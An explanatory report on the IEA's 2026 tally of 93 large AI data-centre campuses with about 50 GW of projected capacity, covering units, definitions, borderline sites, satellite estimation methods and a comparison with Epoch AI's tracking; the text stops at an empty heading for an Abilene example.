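# The IEA's count of 93 AI factories and the comparison of their 50 GW with Great Britain's peak electricity demand

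## What the IEA reported, and the units needed to read it

On 19 November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) published the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, its yearly study of the world's energy system. In it, the agency tracks 93 AI factories, its name for the very large data centres that technology companies are building for artificial intelligence, and puts their combined projected capacity at about 50 gigawatts (GW). That is roughly Great Britain's peak electricity demand, the most power the country draws at any one moment of the year.

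The IEA uses "AI factory" to mean a cutting-edge data centre "specifically designed for AI" (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). The 50 GW is the combined capacity that 93 campuses would have when finished. A campus is a single site with one or more data centre buildings, which companies often build in phases. The IEA estimates present capacity at 17 GW with the help of satellite images, according to the Czech technology site CDR.cz (*93 obřích datacenter umělé inteligence může potřebovat výkon celé Velké Británie*, 2026). About two thirds of the 50 GW has therefore yet to be built.

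### The wording of the finding

A headline from the day of publication probably comes closest in the press to the IEA's own phrasing. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) wrote for Tom's Hardware of "93 large 'AI factories' with projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts". Only "AI factories" is in inner quotation marks, so a reader can safely attribute only those two words to the IEA.

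Other journalists repeated the IEA's numbers but described the 50 GW differently. Udinmwen (2026), in *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*, describes the facilities as consuming 50 GW. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, calls the same figure an "energy requirement". *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Jiemian News item reposted by the Chinese finance portal Eastmoney, describes the projects' combined electricity demand as reaching 50 GW. "Projected capacity" is the better term because capacity is the most power a campus can draw, and its actual use may be well below that.

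The Jiemian item gives "fewer than 100" large projects, which looks like a newsroom's rounding of the 93 in the other articles. It is unclear whether the IEA printed "93" in a sentence or a reporter took it from a chart, because O'Sullivan, Jiemian and CDR.cz give neither a page nor a chapter. CDR.cz lists Udinmwen's article as its source, so it is not independent confirmation. But O'Sullivan's text appears to be a translation from Italian, which suggests that at least two newsrooms got the exact number separately. Reporters in different countries would be unlikely to both arrive at 93 by estimating from the height of a bar. It therefore seems reasonable to treat 93 as the agency's own count, whether it appears in the text or on a chart label.

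In the Jiemian item, the 50 GW figure comes straight after a warning that, if developers built all the data centres planned in some of the main growth markets, those centres would together need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak. The campuses are then an example of how much demand a few sites can create. This context suggests that the IEA's comparison with Great Britain is more about the strain on wires and power stations at a given moment than about the total electricity that AI uses.

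British readers may come across a different 50 GW figure. *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers, mentions 140 proposed data centre schemes in the United Kingdom that could together require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak. The IEA's 50 GW is for 93 large AI campuses worldwide, and the match between the two totals is a coincidence.

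### The agency, the Outlook and its scenarios

Western governments founded the IEA in 1974, after the 1973 oil shock. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh), a special report the IEA published in April 2026, lists 32 member countries and 13 association countries, among them China and India. The agency collects statistics and advises governments on energy, including oil, gas, coal, renewables, electricity markets and efficiency. It does not license data centres or decide who gets a grid connection, so being included in its count gives a campus no official standing.

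The *World Energy Outlook* is the IEA's main annual publication, and data centres are a fairly small part of it. This year's edition appeared during an oil and gas crisis around the Strait of Hormuz. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), a guide to the Outlook for the climate news site Carbon Brief, opens with six highlights. They cover topics such as carbon dioxide emissions, renewables and the demand for cooling, but not AI.

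The Outlook uses scenarios, which describe possible futures under different assumptions about policy. Three are central to the 2026 edition. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that governments have already passed into law or brought into force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into effect, and leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them. The third scenario starts from the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C by 2100 and sets out what the energy system would have to do to meet it. Evans notes that the main scenarios changed little from the 2025 edition despite the Hormuz crisis.

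The IEA's projection of electricity use by data centres is part of its Stated Policies Scenario. Despite the scenario's name, government policy is only one influence on how much electricity data centres will need in 2030, and probably not the largest. Demand also depends on how many chips companies buy, how hard they run them and how fast the equipment becomes more efficient, and a scenario built around policy does not remove the uncertainty about any of these.

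### Power, energy and capacity

Most confusion about the 50 GW comes from mixing up power and energy. Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is the amount of electricity used over a period, which is power multiplied by time. Household bills use kilowatt-hours, while figures for countries and industries usually use terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a billion kilowatt-hours.

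Take a campus of 500 MW, slightly smaller than the average of about 540 MW that comes from dividing 50 GW by 93. A year has 8,760 hours. If the campus ran at full power through every one of them, it would use

500 MW × 8,760 hours = 4,380,000 MWh = 4.38 TWh.

By the same calculation, equipment drawing 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Converting a figure in gigawatts to terawatt-hours requires knowing how long the equipment runs and how much of its capacity it uses.

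The capacity of a data centre is the most power it can draw, whereas in the electricity industry the word usually means the most power a station can produce. Projected capacity is the power a campus should be able to draw later, usually when its last building is finished. The load is the power that a site, or a whole country, is drawing at a given moment. It varies through the day and the year, and its highest value over a period is the peak demand.

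Load factor links these quantities. It is the average load divided by a stated maximum:

load factor = average load ÷ maximum.

For a campus, the maximum used here is its capacity. If the 500 MW campus draws 350 MW on average, its load factor is 70% and it uses about 3.07 TWh in a year, instead of the 4.38 TWh it would use at full capacity. For a country, the maximum is its peak demand, so a country that peaks at 20 GW and averages 12 GW has a load factor of 60%. Two systems with the same maximum can therefore use different amounts of electricity over a year.

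A further distinction lies inside the data centre. IT power is what the computers themselves draw: the processors, memory, storage and network equipment. Facility power is everything the site draws, including the cooling and the losses in transformers and backup systems. The ratio between the two is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which operators usually calculate from a year's energy:

PUE = facility energy ÷ IT energy.

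A PUE of 1.2 means that a site uses 20% more power than its computers alone. A campus with 500 MW of IT power would then need 600 MW from its supply, while a campus with 500 MW of facility power could run only about 417 MW of computers. Developers sometimes announce IT power and sometimes facility power, and on a total of 50 GW the difference would be 8 to 10 GW.

### The global figures beside the 50 GW

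The IEA also estimates the electricity use of all the world's data centres, including the older and smaller ones that store files, run company software or stream video. Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026), a republished UN News story, gives the figure for 2025 as about 485 TWh. That was 17% more than the year before, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IET. The Outlook projects about 1,000 TWh for 2030, roughly 3% of the world's demand according to O'Sullivan. Reaching that level would take growth of 15% to 16% a year, slightly slower than in 2025.

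Some articles instead give 950 TWh for 2030, which is the agency's earlier projection. Global Issues reported it in September, and CDR.cz was still using it six days after the Outlook came out. The two figures differ by only about 5%, and both fit the headline that data centres will roughly double their electricity use.

Dividing these totals by 8.76 gives an average load of about 55 GW for 2025 and about 114 GW for 2030. The 2025 figure is close to 50 GW only by coincidence, since it is the average draw of every data centre in the world, while the 50 GW is the maximum draw of 93 campuses at a later date.

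AI accounts for about three quarters of the projected increase in electricity use, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). For a rise of 515 TWh, that is about 390 TWh. Coverage of the Outlook also applies this fraction to two other quantities. O'Sullivan reports that AI servers will take more than three quarters of 120 GW of new data centre capacity by the end of the decade, and the Jiemian item on Eastmoney reports that three quarters of the new investment goes to data centres dedicated to AI. The shares are similar because all three describe the same buildings, but "three quarters" is ambiguous when quoted without the quantity it refers to.

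The investment came to $565 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects about $4 trillion more by 2030. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, that is $800 billion a year, which matches the annual rate for 2026 in Global Issues. The $32 trillion in the title of Udinmwen's article very likely covers a much longer period. If annual investment rose in a straight line from $800 billion in 2026 to the $1.8 trillion given for 2050 in the UN News story, the total over those 25 years would be about $32.5 trillion.

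The IEA produced its two figures in different ways. To get 50 GW, it identified particular campuses, estimated the capacity of each and added up the estimates. The 1,000 TWh comes from a model that covers all data centres, most of which are not monitored by satellite. Spencer and Singh's report, published seven months before the Outlook, credits Vincent Jacamon with work on the modelling of data centre demand and, separately, Inhoi Heo and Quentin Paletta with work on the geospatial analysis.

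Different events would also affect the tally and the projection. If a developer abandoned one of the 93 campuses, the 50 GW would fall by that campus's capacity, but the projection for 2030 might not change, since the customers could rent computers elsewhere. If chips became more efficient than the IEA assumes, the projected electricity use might fall while the campuses' capacity stayed the same. Switching from the Stated Policies Scenario to another scenario could change the projection but would not add or remove a campus.

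For the same reason, the two cannot simply be added together. The electricity the 93 campuses use in 2030 is already part of the world total that the model estimates. It also cannot be assumed that the campuses make up 50 of the 120 GW of new capacity in O'Sullivan's article. Some of their 17 GW was running before the period began, and the 50 GW is a total on completion, which for some campuses may come after 2030. Morales's full headline combines the two sets of figures, with a doubling of demand by 2030 "adding an entire Great Britain to energy strain". The doubling is a projection for all data centres, in terawatt-hours, while the comparison with Great Britain is based on the 93 campuses' gigawatts.

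## What counts as an AI factory, and which campuses qualify

The IEA defines an AI factory by its purpose and sets no minimum size. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh distinguish AI factories from small facilities that serve one business, sites for web hosting and cloud applications, and large "hyperscale" facilities of the kind Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta run. They write that, until now, companies had built very few data centres specifically to train and run AI models.

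An AI factory uses far more power in the same floor space than an older data centre. In 2020, a rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, drew about 13 kilowatts with 32 Ampere chips from the chip designer Nvidia. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, current in April 2026, draws about 130 kilowatts. Spencer and Singh expected the next design, Rubin, to reach 600 kilowatts. Racks this dense produce more heat than air can easily carry away, so operators increasingly cool them with liquid.

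An AI factory's load also changes more abruptly. Thousands of chips work in step on the same calculation, drawing a lot of power while they compute and much less while they exchange data. At some AI data centres, the load has swung by tens of megawatts, around half of the rated capacity, in less than a second. On-site batteries and other storage can absorb such swings before they disturb the local grid.

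Neither feature works as a test for inclusion, though. Spencer and Singh note that AI factories vary in their technical specifications and business models, and they expect some sites optimised for AI to keep a conventional 400-volt power supply for now. A campus therefore needs no particular equipment to qualify, but its developer must have designed it for AI, which is harder for an outsider to check than its capacity in megawatts.

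The agency's model of electricity demand uses a broader category, "AI-focused data centres". These sites have large numbers of servers containing accelerators, the specialised chips for training and running AI models. Spencer and Singh project that these sites will use around 465 TWh in 2030, about half of the projected total for all data centres. An older data centre with several halls refitted with AI chips could count as AI-focused, but probably not as an AI factory, because it was not designed for AI. The 465 TWh therefore covers more sites than the 93 campuses.

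### Size, stage and unit

The definition has no minimum capacity, so the best guide to how the IEA applies it is an analysis of 21 large AI data centres in the United States. Spencer and Singh write that these sites will have capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW when complete. They do not use the term "AI factories" in that passage, but they very likely mean the same group. The capacity of the 21 sites tripled within 18 months, and according to the IEA's summary of the report, the capacity of AI factories more than tripled over 18 months.

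The count of 93 must include smaller campuses than these, because its average of about 540 MW is less than the capacity of the smallest of the 21. An average of 600 MW would require a total of almost 56 GW, and rounding is unlikely to explain the difference from 50 GW.

It is possible to go a little further. Suppose that all 21 American sites are still in the count and that their planned capacities have not changed. At least one of them has 5 GW and the other 20 have 600 MW or more, so together they account for at least

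5 GW + (20 × 0.6 GW) = 17 GW.

If the 21 sites account for at least 17 GW of the 50 GW, at most 33 GW remains for the other 72 campuses, an average of about 460 MW at most. (The IEA's estimate of the present capacity of all 93 campuses is also 17 GW, but this is a coincidence.) A threshold of 500 MW would not fit, because 72 campuses of that size would need 36 GW. If the 21 sites average 1 GW, which seems more realistic than the minimum, the other 72 average about 400 MW. So if the IEA applies a fixed threshold, it is probably well below 500 MW.

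The count seems to have a lower size limit, since Morales writes of "large" AI factories, which implies that the agency left out smaller ones. Spencer and Singh's report defines a cluster of data centres as a group of facilities within a radius of 100 km that have a combined capacity of at least 500 MW. These facilities can belong to different companies and do any kind of computing, so the 500 MW threshold is not a minimum size for a single AI campus.

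Spencer and Singh describe all 21 American sites as under construction, and finished parts of these sites already had more than 6 GW of capacity by early 2026. A project that had only been announced would therefore probably not have qualified in April. Their study of clusters, which draws on a commercial database, is less strict and includes announced projects that have reached "a credible stage". It is less clear whether the IEA counts a site where the developer has cleared the land but not started to build. When the agency tracked gas power plants for data centres by satellite, it grouped land clearing with construction as evidence of progress, and it may do the same for the campuses.

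The IEA almost certainly counts each campus as one AI factory. A capacity of 5 GW would be far too much for one building, and the IEA estimated installed capacity from the finished floor space at each location. Completing another building on the same site therefore increases the operating capacity but not the number of AI factories.

Spencer and Singh put the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At that price, a campus of average size (540 MW) costs $22 billion to $27 billion. If the site needs 20% more power than its computers, about 450 MW is left for the computers, enough for roughly 3,500 Blackwell racks with 250,000 chips in total. The typical campus in the count is probably somewhat smaller, because a few sites of several gigawatts raise the average.

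### Other uses of the term

Nvidia did much to popularise the phrase "AI factory". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compares a data centre to a factory that takes in electricity and data and produces tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Nvidia uses the term for installations of almost any size, including systems that fit in a company's own server room. A bank with a few racks could therefore own what Nvidia calls an AI factory, though it would be far too small for the IEA's list. The IEA and Nvidia describe similar technology, as one would expect, since Spencer and Singh took their figures on rack density from Nvidia and had an Nvidia employee among their reviewers.

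In the European Union, "AI factories" is the name of a public programme. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body through which the EU and national governments pay for supercomputers, chose the first factories in December 2024. Each offers access to a supercomputer, training and technical help, mainly to start-ups, small companies and researchers. Their machines draw tens of megawatts at most, so probably none of these factories is among the IEA's 93.

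The European Commission also plans a larger type, the "AI gigafactory", with about 100,000 advanced chips. A Blackwell rack uses about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 chips would need about 180 MW, or 215 MW with cooling and electrical losses. That is less than half the average size of an IEA campus, but a European gigafactory could still qualify as an AI factory in the IEA's sense if the agency's threshold is low enough. Spencer and Singh use "gigafactory" differently, for any data centre on the scale of a gigawatt, which is four or five times as large as the European kind.

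"Hyperscale" describes a data centre's size and usually the type of company that runs it. An ordinary hyperscale cloud site stores files, runs company software and serves websites, and may also contain some AI chips. It can be larger than many AI factories without being one. But the terms overlap, and Spencer and Singh also describe the 21 American sites as hyperscale.

### Borderline cases

When a campus is built in phases, the IEA has to decide how much future capacity to count. In 2025 Meta announced that its Hyperion campus in Louisiana would have more than 2 GW by 2030 and up to 5 GW over a longer period. Counting the full plan instead of only the 2030 capacity would add about 3 GW to the IEA's total, or 6% of the 50 GW. The largest of the 21 American sites has a planned capacity of 5 GW, which matches Hyperion's full plan. It may be Hyperion, though other American developers have also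 proposed campuses of several gigawatts. If it is Hyperion, the IEA counts the developer's whole plan, including phases with no firm date.

Sites that mix cloud and AI computing are harder to classify. Spencer and Singh expect many data centres to become hybrids, with some space for AI and some for conventional computing. A note to their chart of the 21 sites refers to "dedicated" AI data centres, which would exclude a true hybrid. But companies also build new AI halls next to older cloud buildings. Meta has had a conventional data centre in New Albany, Ohio, since 2020, and is building its Prometheus AI campus in the same town. It would be sensible to count only the new buildings, although someone would have to decide what each building is for.

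There is little reason to exclude a former cryptocurrency mine if its new buildings are purpose-built for AI, although a strict reading would exclude it because the original site was not. The most valuable things a developer gets from a mine are the land and the grid connection. Mining halls are usually simple air-cooled sheds, which often have to be rebuilt or replaced to house liquid-cooled racks. Galaxy Digital's Helios campus in West Texas, for example, began as a Bitcoin mine, and Galaxy is redeveloping it for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. A mine whose owner had simply replaced the mining machines with AI servers would have a much weaker claim.

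It can be hard to tell where one campus ends and the next begins when neighbouring buildings have different owners. Many companies have data centres close together in Northern Virginia, but it would make no sense to count the whole area as one AI factory, because the facilities are separate and much of their work has nothing to do with AI. The answer is less clear when two companies build AI halls on adjoining plots for the same customer and share a substation. It is also debatable whether xAI's two Colossus sites in Memphis, Tennessee, are one campus or two. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they can train the same model, but this does not make them a single campus, because they are in different parts of the country and connect to different grids.

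Where the IEA draws campus boundaries affects the number of campuses more than their total capacity. If it split ten of its campuses in two, it would have 103 campuses averaging about 485 MW, and the total would still be 50 GW. The total would fall only if some of the halves were too small to meet the threshold. Doubts about later phases, by contrast, affect the total but not the number of campuses.

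### The largest known campuses

Spencer and Singh plot the installed capacity of the 21 American sites against their distance from the nearest city of at least 100,000 people, but do not name the sites. The IEA's online Energy and AI Observatory shows data centre electricity use and digital infrastructure by region rather than by site.

The table below lists seven of the largest campuses whose developers have made their plans public. All seven are likely to be in the IEA's count, but none is confirmed. The planned capacities are those developers announced in 2025, and some may have grown since. Companies seldom publish their operating capacity, so the table gives the state of construction at the end of 2025 instead.

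| Campus and location | Developer | Main user | State at the end of 2025 | Planned capacity | In the IEA's count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Richland Parish, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | Under construction | Over 2 GW by 2030, up to 5 GW later | Likely: its full plan matches the top of the IEA's range for US sites |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Under construction, first capacity due in 2026 | 1 GW | Likely |
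| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | xAI | xAI | Partly built | 1 GW or more | Likely |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | First buildings operating | 2.2 GW | Likely |
| Fairwater, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | Under construction, opening due in 2026 | No total in the 2025 announcement | Likely |
| Fairwater, Atlanta area, Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | First phase operating | No total in the 2025 announcement | Likely |
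| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | OpenAI | Under construction, first 200 MW due in 2026 | 1 GW, within a 5 GW campus | Likely, if the count covers the Gulf |

The five campuses with a stated figure add up to just over 10 GW if Hyperion reaches 5 GW and only Stargate UAE's own 1 GW is counted. Five of the IEA's 93 entries could therefore account for a fifth of its total. Counting the whole Abu Dhabi campus, of which Stargate UAE is only one part, would add another 4 GW.

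Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has an open database of large AI sites called Frontier Data Centers, which offers a partial check on which campuses are among the IEA's 93. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), the database focuses on gigawatt-scale sites, which are well above the IEA's average. It should therefore include most of the IEA's largest campuses, but it probably leaves out many of the smaller ones. A campus in the database is a good candidate for the 93, but one that is missing could still qualify. The check is not fully independent, since Spencer and Singh use Epoch's data on planned gigawatt-scale projects in the Middle East.

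Epoch's cost estimates can also give a rough idea of progress. According to TechSpot, Epoch estimates that construction costs at Prometheus have reached $18 billion. At the IEA's price of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, that would pay for 360 to 450 MW of fully equipped data centre, less than half of the planned gigawatt. However, the two organisations may not include the same items in their costs. If Epoch's figure leaves out the chips, for instance, the same money would have paid for considerably more capacity.

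### Spread by country and developer

The United States very likely has the largest share of the 93 campuses. If all 21 sites from the April analysis are still in the count, they make up 23% of the campuses and, with at least 17 GW, at least a third of the planned capacity. The American share is probably higher, since 17 GW is a minimum and developers have started further campuses since April. For data centres of all kinds, Spencer and Singh give the United States about half of both the world's installed capacity and its announced additions. Half of the 50 GW, or 25 GW, seems a reasonable central guess for the American part of the count.

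Of the 21 American sites, 19 lie within 65 km of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many will eventually need far more power than the nearby city does.

Outside the United States, a country or region can have a large pipeline of data centre projects but few AI factories, or perhaps none. Developers in the Middle East have proposed almost 10 GW of data centres, mostly in a few gigawatt-scale projects, but most projects of that size are at a very early stage. If the IEA requires construction to have started, only a small part of this capacity would count. Southeast Asia has more than 6 GW in its pipeline and the European Union has proposals for 2.3 times its present capacity, but these figures cover every type of data centre.

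A breakdown by developer depends on who counts as the developer. Spencer and Singh attribute the 21 American sites to "major technology companies", which fits the names in the table. Meta and xAI build mainly for themselves, and Amazon is building the New Carlisle campus for Anthropic. At other sites, one company constructs the buildings, another installs and rents out the computers, and a third uses them to train AI models. OpenAI, for example, is the main user of Stargate UAE and of the campus in Abilene, Texas, but would hardly appear in a list of owners. Rankings by owner and by user could therefore look quite different. The first would show how widely the financial risk is spread, and the second would show which AI companies expect to have the most computing power.

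Smaller campuses may also have a different mix of owners. Besides the largest technology companies, Spencer and Singh discuss "neo-clouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out computers for AI. These companies may be more common among the 72 other campuses than among the 21 largest American sites, and they often lease space from developers, including former cryptocurrency miners.

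### Chinese sites

China is the biggest uncertainty in where the campuses are located. It is the world's second largest data centre market, so a global list without Chinese campuses would have an obvious gap. But the April analysis of individual AI sites covered only the United States, and the Chinese figures that Spencer and Singh give are not directly comparable.

They report that in 2025 China registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip. ("Cluster" here means a group of chips that work together, not a group of data centres.) A cluster of 10,000 chips does not need a very large site. At 1.8 kilowatts each, the chips would draw about 18 MW, or 22 MW with cooling and electrical losses. Forty-two clusters of this minimum size would need less than 1 GW in total, which is less than half of what Meta plans for Hyperion by 2030. Chinese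 chips differ from Nvidia's in power use, and some of the clusters are no doubt much larger than the minimum, but the figure does not show how many Chinese sites draw hundreds of megawatts, which is what matters for the IEA's count.

Satellites can photograph a building site in China as easily as one in Texas, but it is harder to establish that the building is for AI, who will use it and how large the finished campus will be. In the United States, researchers can often find this out from documents such as local building permits, which Epoch combines with satellite images. TechSpot describes the result as a record of the American data centre boom. Comparable Chinese documents are harder for foreign researchers to obtain. There is demand for better coverage, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents US-China competition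 as part of the background to this kind of tracking.

The most likely error is that the IEA has missed some Chinese campuses or underestimated their final size. Ten missing campuses of average size would raise the total by about 5 GW, or 11%, and lower the American share. The list could also include Chinese campuses that nobody will build, if the IEA relied on old announcements. Spencer and Singh report that many data centre projects in China were cancelled, and that senior officials, including the president, warned against investing too much in them.

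## How the IEA finds the campuses and estimates their capacity

The IEA has published only an outline of how it estimates capacity from satellite images of finished floor space. Most of that outline is in the April 2026 report, where Spencer and Singh apply the method to the 21 American sites. The November estimate of 17 GW very likely comes from the same method, but the projected 50 GW cannot come from images alone, because most of that capacity has yet to be built.

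### From a list of projects to a figure in gigawatts

The work probably starts with a list of known projects. Spencer and Singh introduce the 21 sites as data centres that major technology companies had already announced, and then examine their location and progress. They tracked gas power plants for data centres in the same order, starting from the records of Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit organisation that catalogues energy projects, and then looking for the plants in satellite images. They could follow 63 plants with 50 GW of capacity, out of a pipeline of more than 75 GW. The rest presumably had no precise location, or none that the analysts could confirm. (This 50 GW is the output of power stations and has nothing to do with the 50 GW of the AI factories.)

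The IEA has not published its list of the 93 campuses. If the method works as described, the count would miss any campus that nobody has announced, even one clearly visible in satellite images.

The analysts then obtain images of each site. Spencer and Singh do not say which satellites take the images, how sharp they are or how often the analysts check a site. Their chart of installed capacity runs from January 2022 to January 2026, so the earlier images probably come from archives. Free images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites would be good enough to measure roofs. Their pixels are 10 metres wide, so misplacing one edge of a large hall, measuring perhaps 200 by 230 metres, by a pixel would change its area by about 5%. The satellites pass over most places about every five days, though cloud spoils some of the images. Counting cooling fans, which are often only a metre or two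 across, requires commercial images with pixels of half a metre or less.

Analysts then have to judge how far construction has got. For the gas plants, Spencer and Singh use four stages: pre-construction, site preparation started, buildings visible and completed. The last stage is not entirely clear, because they describe the same group of plants once as "nearing completion" and once as completed. The IEA has published no such stages for the AI campuses, only the capacity of finished floor space, so a hall with walls but no roof would presumably count as zero.

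The least documented step is the conversion from floor space to power. Spencer and Singh report that floor space and estimated capacity both tripled over the same period, which suggests that the analysts used a roughly constant amount of power per square metre. They may have applied one ratio to every site. But each of the 21 sites also has a stated capacity on completion, so it would be more sensible to give each campus its own ratio:

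installed capacity = planned capacity × finished floor space ÷ total planned floor space.

Under this formula, a campus with a planned capacity of 500 MW and two of its five equal halls finished would count as 200 MW. The satellite estimate would then depend heavily on the developer's announcement, because the images would supply only the finished share. Using a single ratio of power to building area for all sites would avoid this, but it would ignore the large differences in power density between buildings.

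The planned capacity has to come from documents such as company announcements, building permits and grid connection applications. The IEA has not said which of these it used for the 50 GW figure, or how it chose between them when their figures differed.

### What satellite images can show

Land clearing is the earliest visible sign that a developer has started work, and it is easy to spot because bare soil replaces fields or trees. It gives almost no information about capacity, since developers often clear more land than they need for the first phase. Roofs are more useful, but an image from directly above shows the area a building covers, not its total floor space. An analyst who missed the upper floor of a two-storey building would halve the estimate. Shadows and building permits can help analysts work out the number of storeys.

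Cooling equipment is probably the best visible guide to a finished building's capacity. Nearly all the power that computers draw turns into heat, which the fans and chillers outside must be able to remove. Analysts can count these units and estimate the capacity of each from its size or model, but small measurement errors matter. At a given air speed, a fan's airflow is proportional to the square of its diameter, so overestimating the diameter by 10% raises the estimated airflow by 21%. Operators also install spare units, which look the same as the others from above.

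Substations and their transformers give a rough upper limit on a campus's capacity. Spencer and Singh note that data centres often oversize their grid connections at first, and a careful operator will also have a spare transformer.

Gas turbines are visible, but their capacity is an imperfect guide to a campus's demand. Spencer and Singh calculate that a 1 GW data centre running on its own turbines needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of them, to allow for breakdowns and maintenance. They describe a data centre in Tennessee, evidently xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, that started with more than 400 MW of turbines in 2024 and 2025. At those ratios, 400 MW of turbines would reliably support 235 to 310 MW of demand. The operator later reduced the number of turbines when a 150 MW grid connection became available, so an analyst who relied on turbines alone might have concluded that the site was shrinking.

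Ordinary images do not show how many chips are inside a building. Operators install servers gradually, and a hall looks much the same from above whether its racks are empty or full. Images also cannot show how much power a site is drawing at a given moment, although thermal cameras can sometimes show whether equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, used thermal images taken from an aircraft as evidence that 33 gas turbines were operating at xAI's Memphis site. But a warm turbine could be running at half power, and the images did not measure how much power the computers were using.

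Satellite images also cannot show who has rented a hall, whether the customer will use it for AI, or whether the local utility has agreed to supply the later phases. This information matters most for the part of the 50 GW that has not yet been built.

### The tripling in 18 months

The IEA reported in April 2026 that capacity at the 21 American sites had tripled between the middle of 2024 and January 2026, when it reached just over 6 GW. The agency did not publish the starting value, but a tripling implies about 2 GW. At that pace, capacity doubles in a little over 11 months.

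*Powering the Digital Economy*, a set of IEA slides from June (Kauf, 2026), labels the same series "cumulative installed capacity". The series therefore measures what developers have built, which is closer to operating capacity than to the projected 50 GW. Some of the finished space may still have lacked servers or power, so 6 GW is best read as an upper limit on what the 21 sites could draw at the time.

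The 6 GW is best compared with the November estimate of 17 GW, which also describes present capacity but covers 93 campuses worldwide instead of 21 in the United States. Comparing it with the 50 GW would falsely suggest that AI factories had grown eightfold in less than a year. The 6 GW and 17 GW estimates appear compatible. If the American sites had kept growing at the same pace for another ten months, they would have reached about 11 GW by November. That would leave 6 GW for the other 72 campuses, or a little over 80 MW each, which seems plausible for smaller sites that are mostly still under construction.

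The tripling is also partly a result of how the IEA chose the sites. It selected very large data centres that were under construction in 2026, many of which would have had little or nothing built in 2024. A group selected this way will almost always show rapid growth. The selection also leaves out older AI halls, which were already running and had less room to expand.

The IEA estimates that electricity use by AI-focused data centres, a broader group than the 21 sites, rose by 50% in 2025, while the capacity of the 21 sites was slightly more than doubling each year. Some of the difference comes from older sites in the broader group, and some probably from the delay between finishing a hall and filling it with working computers. The tripling is therefore good evidence that developers are building the largest campuses quickly, but it does not measure how fast AI's electricity use is growing.

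### Epoch AI's public tracking

Epoch AI's open database gives outsiders something to compare with the IEA's unpublished list. Epoch uses company statements as well as images and permits, and it pays close attention to cooling equipment. It publishes an estimate for each site, so readers can check the figures against other evidence.

The database grew from more than 60 large sites in operation or under construction in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*) to 96 by 18 November, of which 76 were operating and 20 were under construction (AIAIAI.FYI, *AI data center map*). As the list gets longer, it must be taking in smaller campuses, and it probably now includes many of less than a gigawatt.

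Epoch counted 96 sites and the IEA counted 93, in lists that appeared a day apart. The IEA already uses some of Epoch's data and could have started from Epoch's list, in which case the similar totals would be little evidence that either list is complete. It is equally possible that the two organisations chose different sites and arrived at similar numbers by chance.

Epoch's count of 76 operating sites is consistent with the IEA's finding that only a third of the projected capacity exists. A campus with one working hall and seven unfinished ones can count as operating in Epoch's database even though most of its planned capacity hasn't been built.

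Comparing total capacity is harder because Liang reports computing power. Epoch measures this in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would do the same work. In July the sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kW, or 1.3 kW per chip, and cooling and electrical losses might bring this to 1.5 kW. If every chip were an H100, the sites would need about 18 GW. A newer Blackwell chip does roughly two and a half times as much work and draws 1.8 kW, or about 2.2 kW with cooling and losses, so the sites would need about 10 GW if every chip were a Blackwell.

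The real sites use a mix of chips, including some from Google and Amazon, so 10 to 18 GW is a rough range. The IEA's 17 GW is near the top of it, which is reasonable because the agency's figure is four months newer and covers more campuses. The comparison shows only broad agreement.

The 12 million H100-equivalents were about 27% of the AI computing power in use worldwide. The rest was presumably in ordinary cloud data centres and sites too small for the list. The IEA's 93 campuses may well account for a similarly small share, in which case their current 17 GW is much less than the power available to AI as a whole.

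Liang also reports that only three of the 60 largest sites were in China. This may be partly because trackers working from public documents miss Chinese campuses, but American companies are also building more of the very largest sites. Without better Chinese data, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributes.

Epoch dates its projections for sites that are still growing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the campus, where Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them, will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips by the last quarter of 2028. That is more than two fifths of the July total for all the tracked sites. The campus would need about 4.4 GW if its chips were as efficient as Blackwell, or 2.2 GW if they were twice as efficient. Converting Epoch's long-range projections into gigawatts therefore requires guessing which chips companies will be buying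 two years from now.

Spencer and Singh give no margin of error for the capacity of the 21 sites, and comparing totals cannot produce one. Testing the methods on a single campus whose developer has published enough detail is a better way to judge their accuracy.

### A worked example at Abilene

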